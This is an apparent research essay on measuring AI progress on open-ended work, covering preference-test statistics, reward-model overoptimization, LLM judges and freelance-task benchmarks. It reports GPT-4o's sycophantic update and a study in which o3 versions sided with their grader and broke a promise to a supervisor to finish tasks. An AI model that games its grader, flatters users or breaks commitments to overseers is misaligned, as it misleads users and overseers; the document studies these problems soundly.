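Many improvements in machine learning are small, and small differences take a lot of judgments to detect. Suppose experts compare answers from a new model and an old one, and prefer the new one with probability $p$. A conventional test allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of finding one that exists. The number of comparisons it needs is roughly

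$$N \approx \frac{1.96}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

Detecting a 60% preference takes about 194 comparisons. Detecting a 52% preference, whose margin over 50% is one-fifth as large, takes about 4,900, or about 25 times as many.

If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs ten minutes per comparison, detecting the 60% preference costs about $3,200 and detecting the 52% preference about $82,000. Twenty-five improvements of the smaller size would add up to a model that experts prefer to the original 88% of the time, under the rating formula that public leaderboards use. Confirming all 25 would cost about $2 million, or about $20 million if only one idea in ten works and the developer has to test 250. A large AI company could afford that, but most university groups could not. Speech researchers could get equivalent information every hour by running a program.

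A developer can still make progress without being sure that each change is an improvement. Suppose half of all ideas make the model better by a small step, enough for evaluators to prefer the better version 52% of the time, and half make it worse by the same amount. A developer who runs 100 comparisons per idea and keeps whichever version wins will choose correctly about 66% of the time. Testing 49 ideas this way takes as many comparisons as one careful test and improves the model by 7.6 steps on average. The careful test gains at most half a step on average, because its single idea has only an even chance of being good.

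But rough tests can make a model worse when most ideas are bad. If only one idea in ten improves the model and each of the others harms it by the same amount, most of the changes accepted under the same rule will be harmful ones that scored well by chance. After 49 ideas, the model would be about 12 steps worse than at the start. The developer could demand more evidence before accepting a change, but that would again take the resources that careful tests require. Good research judgment would help by raising the share of ideas that work, but it is also one of the abilities that developers find hardest to evaluate.

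### When more optimization makes the result worse

Searching harder against a real proxy can make results worse, which never happens in the selection formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect, using reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large reward model stood in for people and supplied the "gold" score. Smaller reward models, trained on its choices, served as the proxies.

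Gao and colleagues then optimized answers against the proxies and recorded what happened to the gold score. One method was best-of-$n$, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. They expressed the amount of optimization as $d$, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started (the KL divergence). The gold scores fitted two formulas:

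$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ score rises to 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, then falls back to its starting level at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

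The noise in the selection formula can't explain the fall, because with normal errors a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, even if the increase is smaller than hoped. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy would learn to favour length. Optimization would then produce answers so much longer than those in the data that extra length no longer helps. In the selection formula, the correlation $\rho$ decreases as the search moves away from answers like those in the training data, and eventually becomes negative.

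*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made the proxies better, but could not describe the relation as cleanly as they could for the size of the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

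$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

This is similar to choosing the best of $n$ variants. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about any others. The expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, so the gain cannot grow faster than the square root of $\log M$. A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop optimizing early, because going further mostly exploits the proxy's errors.

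Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the preferences, which is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on unreliable judges. But extra data helps little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The theory assumes a fixed set of comparisons chosen in advance, so it doesn't rule out faster gains from collecting new ones as the model improves. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting the optimization into rounds with fresh feedback would raise the final score.

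In these experiments the researchers could see when the gold score peaked. A developer who trains a model on an open-ended task sees only the proxy, which usually keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. The developer needs some independent check, such as occasional comparisons by experts, to know when to stop. The gold models also leave out one source of error, which is that people may prefer answers that only appear to be what they want.

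### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. An update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Testing changes one at a time and keeping those that score better can miss problems caused by combining them.

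OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The release began on April 24. By April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

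Collecting more ratings would not have helped, because the problem was bias. Many users like being agreed with, and a larger sample would only have measured this preference more precisely. The thumbs-up count was also more objective than the judgment of the testers who had doubts, which relied on taste. OpenAI has since said it will block releases based on such judgments even when the numbers look good.

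The episode weakens the case for replacing objective evaluation with user feedback, but does not refute it. OpenAI noticed the problem within days by watching how people used the model, and added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It could respond quickly partly because excessive flattery is easy to recognise once someone points it out. By contrast, a bias toward research plans that sound good but produce nothing useful could go unnoticed for years.

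### Models that learn what the grader wants

Gao and colleagues trained models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones. Newer models do reason about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run focused on capabilities and without safety training, answered 4.

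Such examples don't show how common the behaviour is. A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do the job properly will act alike whenever the grader rewards good work. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tells them apart by changing what the model believes. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the leadership's.

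The team applied this to four versions of o3 from different stages of the same training run. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the leadership, users or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training. So the shift toward the grader did not simply come from later versions absorbing the documents better.

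In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

The rise was clear in only two of the four main coding tests, and it was smaller and mixed in the other two. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority and tried to identify it. This worked in most cases, but the model trained to please users still leaned toward the grader in three of the four tests. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the model that OpenAI released.

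If the trend is general, training gradually makes scores less informative. A model can then score well because it does good work or because it can predict what the grader checks, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone. This does little harm where the grader checks everything that matters, as a proof checker nearly does. On an open-ended task, the grader misses more, and a model optimized for the grader's score gains nothing by doing well on the parts the grader misses. Changing the criteria during training, as some work with rubrics does, may help for a while, since the model has to keep learning what the grader checks.

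### Rankings that hold up when scores do not

Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that ImageNet rankings usually carry over to other image data, even though the scores change a great deal from one dataset to another. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Rankings are enough for researchers choosing between models, who need to know only which is better.

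*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on newly collected photographs. On one version of the new test, the 13 leading models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points of accuracy, a large drop given that only 1.6 points separated the first from the thirteenth. Yet none of them moved more than one place in the ranking.

For a much harsher test, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it while keeping the same scale and number of classes. They took the images from a noisy collection of web pages, choosing them by their captions without looking at the pictures. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each new design improved on earlier ones by a similar relative amount.

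ImageNet was far from a perfect test. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of its images have more than one plausible label. The ImageNet contest also counted an answer as correct only if the official label was among a model's five guesses, so a model could name several things that were in a picture and still get no credit. Better designs came out ahead anyway. The ranking also held up after years of competition on the same test images, but researchers competed by adjusting designs and training on other images, which probably exploits a test's flaws much less than training a model directly on the test score.

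Rankings are less dependable when a benchmark combines many tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks vote for models. In the paper's example, three models compete on nine tasks and are ranked by how often each beats the others. Models 1 and 2 tie for first place. When a fourth model is added, model 2 beats it on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 takes the lead, although neither model's performance on the tasks has changed.

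Choosing tasks that all rank the models the same way would avoid this, but the benchmark would then measure little more than a single task does. Zhang and Hardt examined 18 existing benchmarks and found that the more the tasks disagreed, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. These changes included adding weak models and adding random errors to the labels of some tasks.

Language-model benchmarks disagree partly because models are not equally prepared for each test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings became substantially more consistent after every model had adapted to each test through a short round of reinforcement learning, which needed no separate training data. Rankings of language models may therefore be more stable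 than they appear, at least for closely related tasks with right answers.

Open-ended work is harder to evaluate because one piece of work can be better than another in some ways and worse in others. One research plan may be more original, for example, and another more likely to succeed. If graders score each quality separately and add up the scores, someone has to decide how much each quality counts, and the ranking may depend on that decision. Two laboratories that weight the qualities differently could both make steady progress by their own scores and still disagree about which was ahead.

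## Whether AI models can judge work at their own level

A model can grade a research plan in seconds, while an expert may need an hour. If model judges were accurate enough, they could supply most of the feedback that open-ended tasks lack. They would especially need to grade the newest models accurately, because developers are trying to improve those models. But a new model is often at least as capable as any available judge.

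To use a language model as a judge, a developer prompts it with a question and an answer, perhaps with a rubric or a reference answer, and asks for a score. The developer can also give it two answers and ask which is better. These judges have well-known biases. They tend to favour their own answers, longer answers and answers with lists, and their choice can depend on which answer comes first.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a weak judge can rank better models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and its answers serve as the key. Model A gets 85% right, model B gets 95% right, and both are right wherever the judge is. Model A disagrees with the judge only on the 5% of questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so it scores 95%. Model B disagrees on 15%, so it scores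 85%. Real models overlap less neatly, but something similar happened when Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B mark the ten leading models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Llama, which gets 79% of MMLU right, ranked the ten models in a very different order from the true one.

A judge that agrees with experts on 95% of answers can still rank models in the wrong order. It could overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five, so it guarantees the right order only for models more than ten points apart. The best models often differ by one or two points.

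### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

Developers can correct a judge's bias by having experts score a small random sample of answers that the judge also scores. Suppose a judge approves 82% of a model's answers to a large set of questions. Of 500 other answers that experts also scored, the judge approves 80% and the experts approve 75%. The judge's approval rate seems to be five points too high, so the corrected estimate is 77%.

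In general, let $s$ be an expert's score for an answer and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's score, each either 1 or 0. With $N$ answers that only the judge scored and $n$ that both scored, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

The first term is the average of the judge's scores and the second is the correction. Judge scores cost so little to produce that $N$ can be very large, and most of the error then comes from the second term. If the judge is poor, this estimate can be less precise than one from the expert scores alone. Statisticians avoid this by giving the judge less weight when its scores track the experts' less closely.

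### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels the best possible correction can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores across a model's answers. Even with unlimited judge scores,

$$\frac{\text{labels needed with the judge}}{\text{labels needed without it}} \geq 1 - \rho^2$$

The judge accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the experts' scores, and estimating the rest still requires expert labels. By the main theorem, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the new model answers correctly. A test that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge therefore needs at least 500 with such a judge.

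This happens because a good model makes few mistakes, and a judge that is no better than the model makes at least as many of its own. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a judge is wrong about 100 of the answers, the judge at best catches all 100 wrong answers and rejects 100 right ones. Half the answers it rejects are then right. $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and a test that needed 1,000 expert labels would still need 556. If the judge instead rejects 50 right answers and approves 50 wrong ones, the test needs 802. If all its mistakes are approvals of wrong answers, it approves everything and saves no labels.

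The theorem assumes that experts score a random sample, that the corrected estimate is unbiased, and that the correction doesn't use any knowledge of which questions the judge finds hard. It also applies only where judging an answer is about as difficult as producing one. Dorner and colleagues show that, for the standard correction, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit on label savings from a factor of two to a factor of four. With a tenth as many mistakes, the limit is a factor of 20, which would reduce 1,000 labels to 50. So the theorem is only a weak constraint on tasks where checking is much easier than doing, and Leike and Wentworth disagree about how common such tasks are.

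Allowing some bias avoids another of the assumptions. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the expert labels to estimate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then rule out any estimate that implies rates outside those ranges. This lowered the squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more labels, which is useful but far less than a tenfold gain.

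In practice, judges save fewer labels than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the most labels that real judges could save on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions. The saving was below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on MMLU it was often far below. They also report that in other researchers' work, a judge was rarely worth more than 50% extra labels. At that rate, a test that needs 1,000 labels without a judge needs about 667 with one.

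#### Choosing between two pieces of work

On open-ended tasks, evaluators often compare two pieces of work instead of marking each one right or wrong. The theorem's condition may then fail, because an evenly matched model wins only half its comparisons, and a judge can easily agree with experts more often than that. The first result still applies. If each side wins about half the time and the judge's errors are symmetrical, a judge that agrees with the experts a share $a$ of the time has a correlation of

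$$\rho = 2a - 1$$

If the judge agrees with experts 85% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, then $\rho^2 = 0.49$ and about half as many expert labels are needed. Confirming a small improvement, where experts prefer the new model 52% of the time, would then cost about $42,000 in expert time instead of $82,000. Cutting the number of labels tenfold would require about 97% agreement.

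These limits apply to measuring a model rather than training it. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality and its errors behave like noise, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several variants still gets 70% of the gain that a perfect judge would give. A developer can therefore use a mediocre judge to search for better variants, as Goel and colleagues did with research plans, but paying experts to confirm the results remains expensive.

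### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often model judges agree with experts about one kind of open-ended work, proposals for AI safety research. The study started with 93 proposals by people in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have motivated it. After some editing, 45 questions remained, and the same model wrote 135 new proposals for them.

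Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher who was strongly confident about both had scored them at least two points apart after the discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

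This filtering was necessary because, before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement was 68% for strongly confident judgments after discussion and an estimated 77% for the pairs in the final benchmark. Many of those pairs combine proposals that no second researcher had scored together, so the estimate may compare scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

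The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. The other 18 models did no better than chance. By the formula for comparisons, a judge with 60% agreement would reduce the number of expert labels needed by 4%. A second researcher, with 77% agreement, would reduce it by 29%.

With only 92 pairs, the sampling error is large. The standard error of a 60% score is

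$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.051$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A single model that guessed would reach 60% about 3% of the time. If 19 models all guessed independently, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them did so. The true error is probably larger still, since the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The gap between 60% and 77% is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. Reducing the interval to three points either way would take about 1,000 pairs.

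Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning effort, and it got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one fitted the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

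General ability does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgment. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on broader tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, any score between about 40% and 60% could come from guessing, so the test can't show which of the weaker models judges better.

#### Ten minutes per proposal

A more basic problem with the comparison with humans is that neither side had much time. Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. That is hardly enough to look up the related work, let alone find out whether an idea would succeed. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) per comparison. The models did worse than the researchers, but each model worked alone, while the researchers revised their scores after talking to a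 colleague. We don't know how either would do with a day for each proposal.

The 77% agreement rate between researchers also limits how well any judge could do. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two equally reliable researchers make independent mistakes. They would agree 77% of the time if each were right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with either of them only about 87% of the time, too rarely to cut the number of labels tenfold. Averaging several researchers' opinions would produce better labels, but it would take more of the expert time that the judge is supposed to save.

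### Proposals that reviewers found unsound

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower kind of judgment on many more examples. It measured whether a model can tell, before anyone runs an experiment, that the experiment could not support the intended conclusion. For example, a proposal might compare a new method with a badly chosen alternative, or test the method on data already used to develop it.

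They started from 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose reviewers give each paper a separate score for soundness. They kept papers on which the reviewers largely agreed, and dropped those with middling scores. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, of which 641 counted as sound and 458 as unsound.

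Twelve models judged the proposals and, on average, approved 74.0% of the unsound ones and 91.8% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong, approval fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals and 36.2% for sound ones. The gap between the two rates was 18 points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

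Individual models differed widely from the average. Llama 3.3 70B approved 98% of the unsound proposals, while GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 under the ordinary prompt, approved 35% of them and 75% of the sound ones. Those rates correspond to a $\rho^2$ of about 0.15, so GPT-5.4 would save about 15% of the expert labels. Its approval rate for 100 sound proposals fell from 77% to 1% when the researchers gave them experiments that did not match their hypotheses, but it had more difficulty detecting subtler flaws. The 12 models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026, so current judges may do better.

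The conference reviewers' labels may be unreliable because the reviewers read the whole paper, and disappointing results or poor writing may have lowered their opinion of a sound plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Within this set, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers called unsound and 65.3% of those that the conference reviewers had marked down. The reviewers' knowledge of the results therefore does not seem to explain the models' leniency.

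The labels don't show how well a person would do at the same task, because only one researcher judged each of the 327 proposals. Nobody knows how often a second researcher would have agreed, and the experience with safety proposals suggests it might not be very often. The labels also don't show which proposals led to good research, since a well-designed experiment can address a question nobody cares about.

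### Giving the judge more evidence

Optimists about model judges can reply that these tests handicap the models. A model that only reads a proposal has to rely on what it learned in training, while a human reviewer can look up earlier work, run the code or ask a colleague.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error a judge can miss. Someone asked an AI system what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

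Across a collection of such cases, three judges were 57–59% accurate without the source material and 78–80% accurate with it, where guessing gives 50%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing source. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges still found 98% of the errors they found with all of it.

Extra material does not always help a judge. Kumar and colleagues found that giving judges a correct reference summary along with a news article made them much worse at assessing other summaries of it, perhaps because they treated harmless differences as errors. Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make a system's answers worse. In one experiment, a model's answers met 84% of the requirements at first, but only 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the requirements. Simply telling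 the model to revise its answers instead raised the figure to 87%, and giving it a correct list of the faults raised it to 90%.

The researchers, who work for a company called Hosho, wrote down their predictions in advance. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested came true to the degree they had specified, so their measurements deserve more weight than their theory. The errors were also of a kind that a judge can find by comparing a text with its source, whereas the most relevant evidence for judging a research proposal is the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

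#### Agents as judges

Agent judges collect their own evidence, for example by running a program, searching the web, inspecting the files that another agent has changed, or asking a second judge to criticise their verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five agent judges with three judges that reason about an answer without using tools.

The agents had no consistent advantage over judges without tools. On one benchmark, TIR-Judge, an agent that can run code, scored 83.7%, and the best judge without tools scored 73.9%. On another, TIR-Judge scored 66.7%, slightly below the best judge without tools at 67.7%, and the other four agents scored between 45% and 52%. The judges used different underlying models, most of them small, and some had more training for judging than others, so one can't attribute the differences to tools alone. You et al. also point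 out that these benchmarks present fixed pairs of answers and hardly test whether a judge can find missing evidence, which agents are supposed to be good at.

In a more relevant trial from *SoundnessBench*, Ho and colleagues gave some of their proposals to an agent that searches the scientific literature before scoring an idea. At first it passed almost everything. With a higher pass mark, it approved 73.3% of the sound proposals but also 65.7% of the unsound ones. A proposal's flaws may lie in its logic, where further reading doesn't help. This was a single agent, though, and it could not run a small version of the proposed experiment, which is probably the most useful thing an agent judge could do.

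Checks of that kind make part of an open-ended judgment objective, but they make the judge slower and more expensive, which matters most in training. The judge can also fail in new ways, such as by checking the wrong claim, misreading a result or following instructions hidden in the work.

### Whether judges keep up with new models

The number of labels an AI judge can save is limited by how many mistakes it makes compared with the model it evaluates. Judges will probably improve in absolute terms as models do. But if each new model is better at both producing and judging work, the best judge of the newest model will still be a model of about the same level. The savings would grow only if judges improved faster than the models they judge.

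A judge model that isn't updated can become less accurate as the models it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to mathematics problems. All the training answers came from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems. When tested on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%, the judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the judge and the training method. Judges trained on the newer models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on the older ones.

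Losses of a few points are manageable, and retraining made up for them in most cases. But the researchers had an answer key, so they could easily make new training data. On open-ended tasks, experts would have to provide new labels each time the models changed enough to require retraining. The judges were also fairly small open models, and Singh and colleagues found that the judges did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training. A judge trained on last year's research proposals would probably be somewhat less accurate on this year's.

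### Checking judges against outcomes

Both benchmarks use experts' opinions of research proposals as ground truth, so they would mark a model wrong whenever it was right and the experts were wrong. Neither can therefore show that a model has better judgment than the experts. It would be better to label the proposals by how the research turned out.

*TastyBench* uses citations to test a model's research taste. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models by how many citations per month they received over the next 15 months. A model then reads a summary of each paper's approach and ranks the papers by comparing them in pairs. The correlation between the two rankings is the measure of the model's taste. However, citations partly reflect fashion and the authors' fame. Every paper also had at least 20 citations, so the comparison leaves out the ideas that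 failed. And a model whose training data include later papers may have learned from them which approaches caught on.

*TasteVal* measures outcomes more directly. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, another program carries them out, and the score depends on what the experiments achieve. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempt with less than half the experimental computing, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This suggests that a model can have good judgment about experiments when it sees the results as it goes, which is a different ability from recognising a good proposal on paper.

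A decisive test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could collect 400 small proposals written by the newest models, have both experts and model judges predict which would work best, and then carry out all of them, including those rated poorly. At *TasteVal*'s limit of 40 hours on a high-end processor per run, this would take up to 16,000 processor-hours, which a large AI company could easily afford. Comparing the results in 200 separate pairs would measure a judge's accuracy to within about six or seven percentage points. The researchers would also have to repeat the test after training a model against the judge, because a judge that is accurate about ordinary proposals may be wrong about proposals written to get high ratings from it.

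If the model judges predicted the outcomes about as well as the experts, and still did after that training, the fourth premise of the stall argument would mostly fail, at least for small research projects. If the experts did much better than the judges, their time would remain a bottleneck. Both might do little better than chance, which would not be surprising given how little the safety researchers agreed before their discussions. In that case expert opinion would be a poor source of feedback too, and the quickest way to find out which proposals are good would be to run the experiments.

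## What has happened to progress on open-ended tasks

If the stall argument is right, AI should by now have almost stopped improving at work that only people can grade. Since 2025, several groups have paid people to grade such work, from jewellery design to corporate strategy, so there is a short record to compare with that prediction.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and edited audio. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects from freelancers, who supplied the written brief, the input files and their finished work. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

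An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

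The rise in automation rates since October 2025 is hard to reconcile with a stall. The best agent that month, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% (six projects). By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% (99 projects) for that model, with a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. The next best model in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5, reached 21.3%.

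Some of the early gain came from giving the models more help. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety provided more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. Nobody has reported results for the older models under these conditions, so it's unclear how much of the rise to 15.8% is due to better models.

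The graders may also be less reliable than their 94.4% agreement rate in 2025 suggests. Almost every project failed, and two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex, though more experienced graders and more time could help.

Human grading was affordable. A grader took 11.4 minutes per project on average, so three graders could assess a model on all 240 projects in about 137 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs less than $14,000, which a developer could easily pay every month to find out whether its models were improving.

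The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which opened both pieces of work and inspected them as a client might. After calibration on older models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human graders had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. One project asked for a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, and a judge would notice this only by opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so a developer could use it to choose between models but not to measure how good they were.

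### Improvement that a pass rate hides

The 2025 automation rates ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%, a difference of only four projects. Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare the agents' work directly, and found much larger differences. On a rating scale with the human professionals fixed at 1,000, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, so graders would favour Manus's work over Gemini's in about 64% of comparisons. Newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones, even though clients would have rejected nearly all of their work.

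Steady improvement can go unnoticed. Suppose the quality of a model's work is normally distributed across projects with a standard deviation of 1, and clients accept only work above a fixed threshold. Each new model raises the average by 0.5.

| Average quality, relative to the threshold | Share accepted | Projects accepted out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| −2.5 | 0.6% | 1 |
| −2.0 | 2.3% | 5 |
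| −1.5 | 6.7% | 16 |
| −1.0 | 15.9% | 38 |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 74 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 120 |

Every step is the same size, but the first two add five accepted projects and the last two add 82. Someone who tried only the first three models might conclude that AI was useless for this work and not getting better, while someone who saw only the last three might think progress had suddenly sped up.

On the same assumptions, the actual rise from 2.5% to 15.8% corresponds to an improvement of 0.96 in average quality, and the rise from 15.8% to 41.3% corresponds to an improvement of 0.78. The second rise is about twice as large in percentage points but implies a slightly smaller improvement in quality, though it took less time.

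One of the projects requires a design for an engagement ring with a different centre stone. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's design much better than those of earlier models, but still unprofessional because of its crude, rounded prongs. In the automation rate, the design counts as a failure, as an empty file would.

A low pass rate isn't evidence of hidden progress, however, because a model that had stopped improving would also have one. To tell whether models are improving, graders have to compare work from older and newer models side by side, which took about 17 minutes per comparison in the Remote Labor Index.

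### Professional documents and executive decisions

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks based on the work of professionals who average 14 years of experience. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval* that models were improving roughly linearly and that the best were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. The Remote Labor Index came out in the same month, and the best agent scored 2.5% on it.

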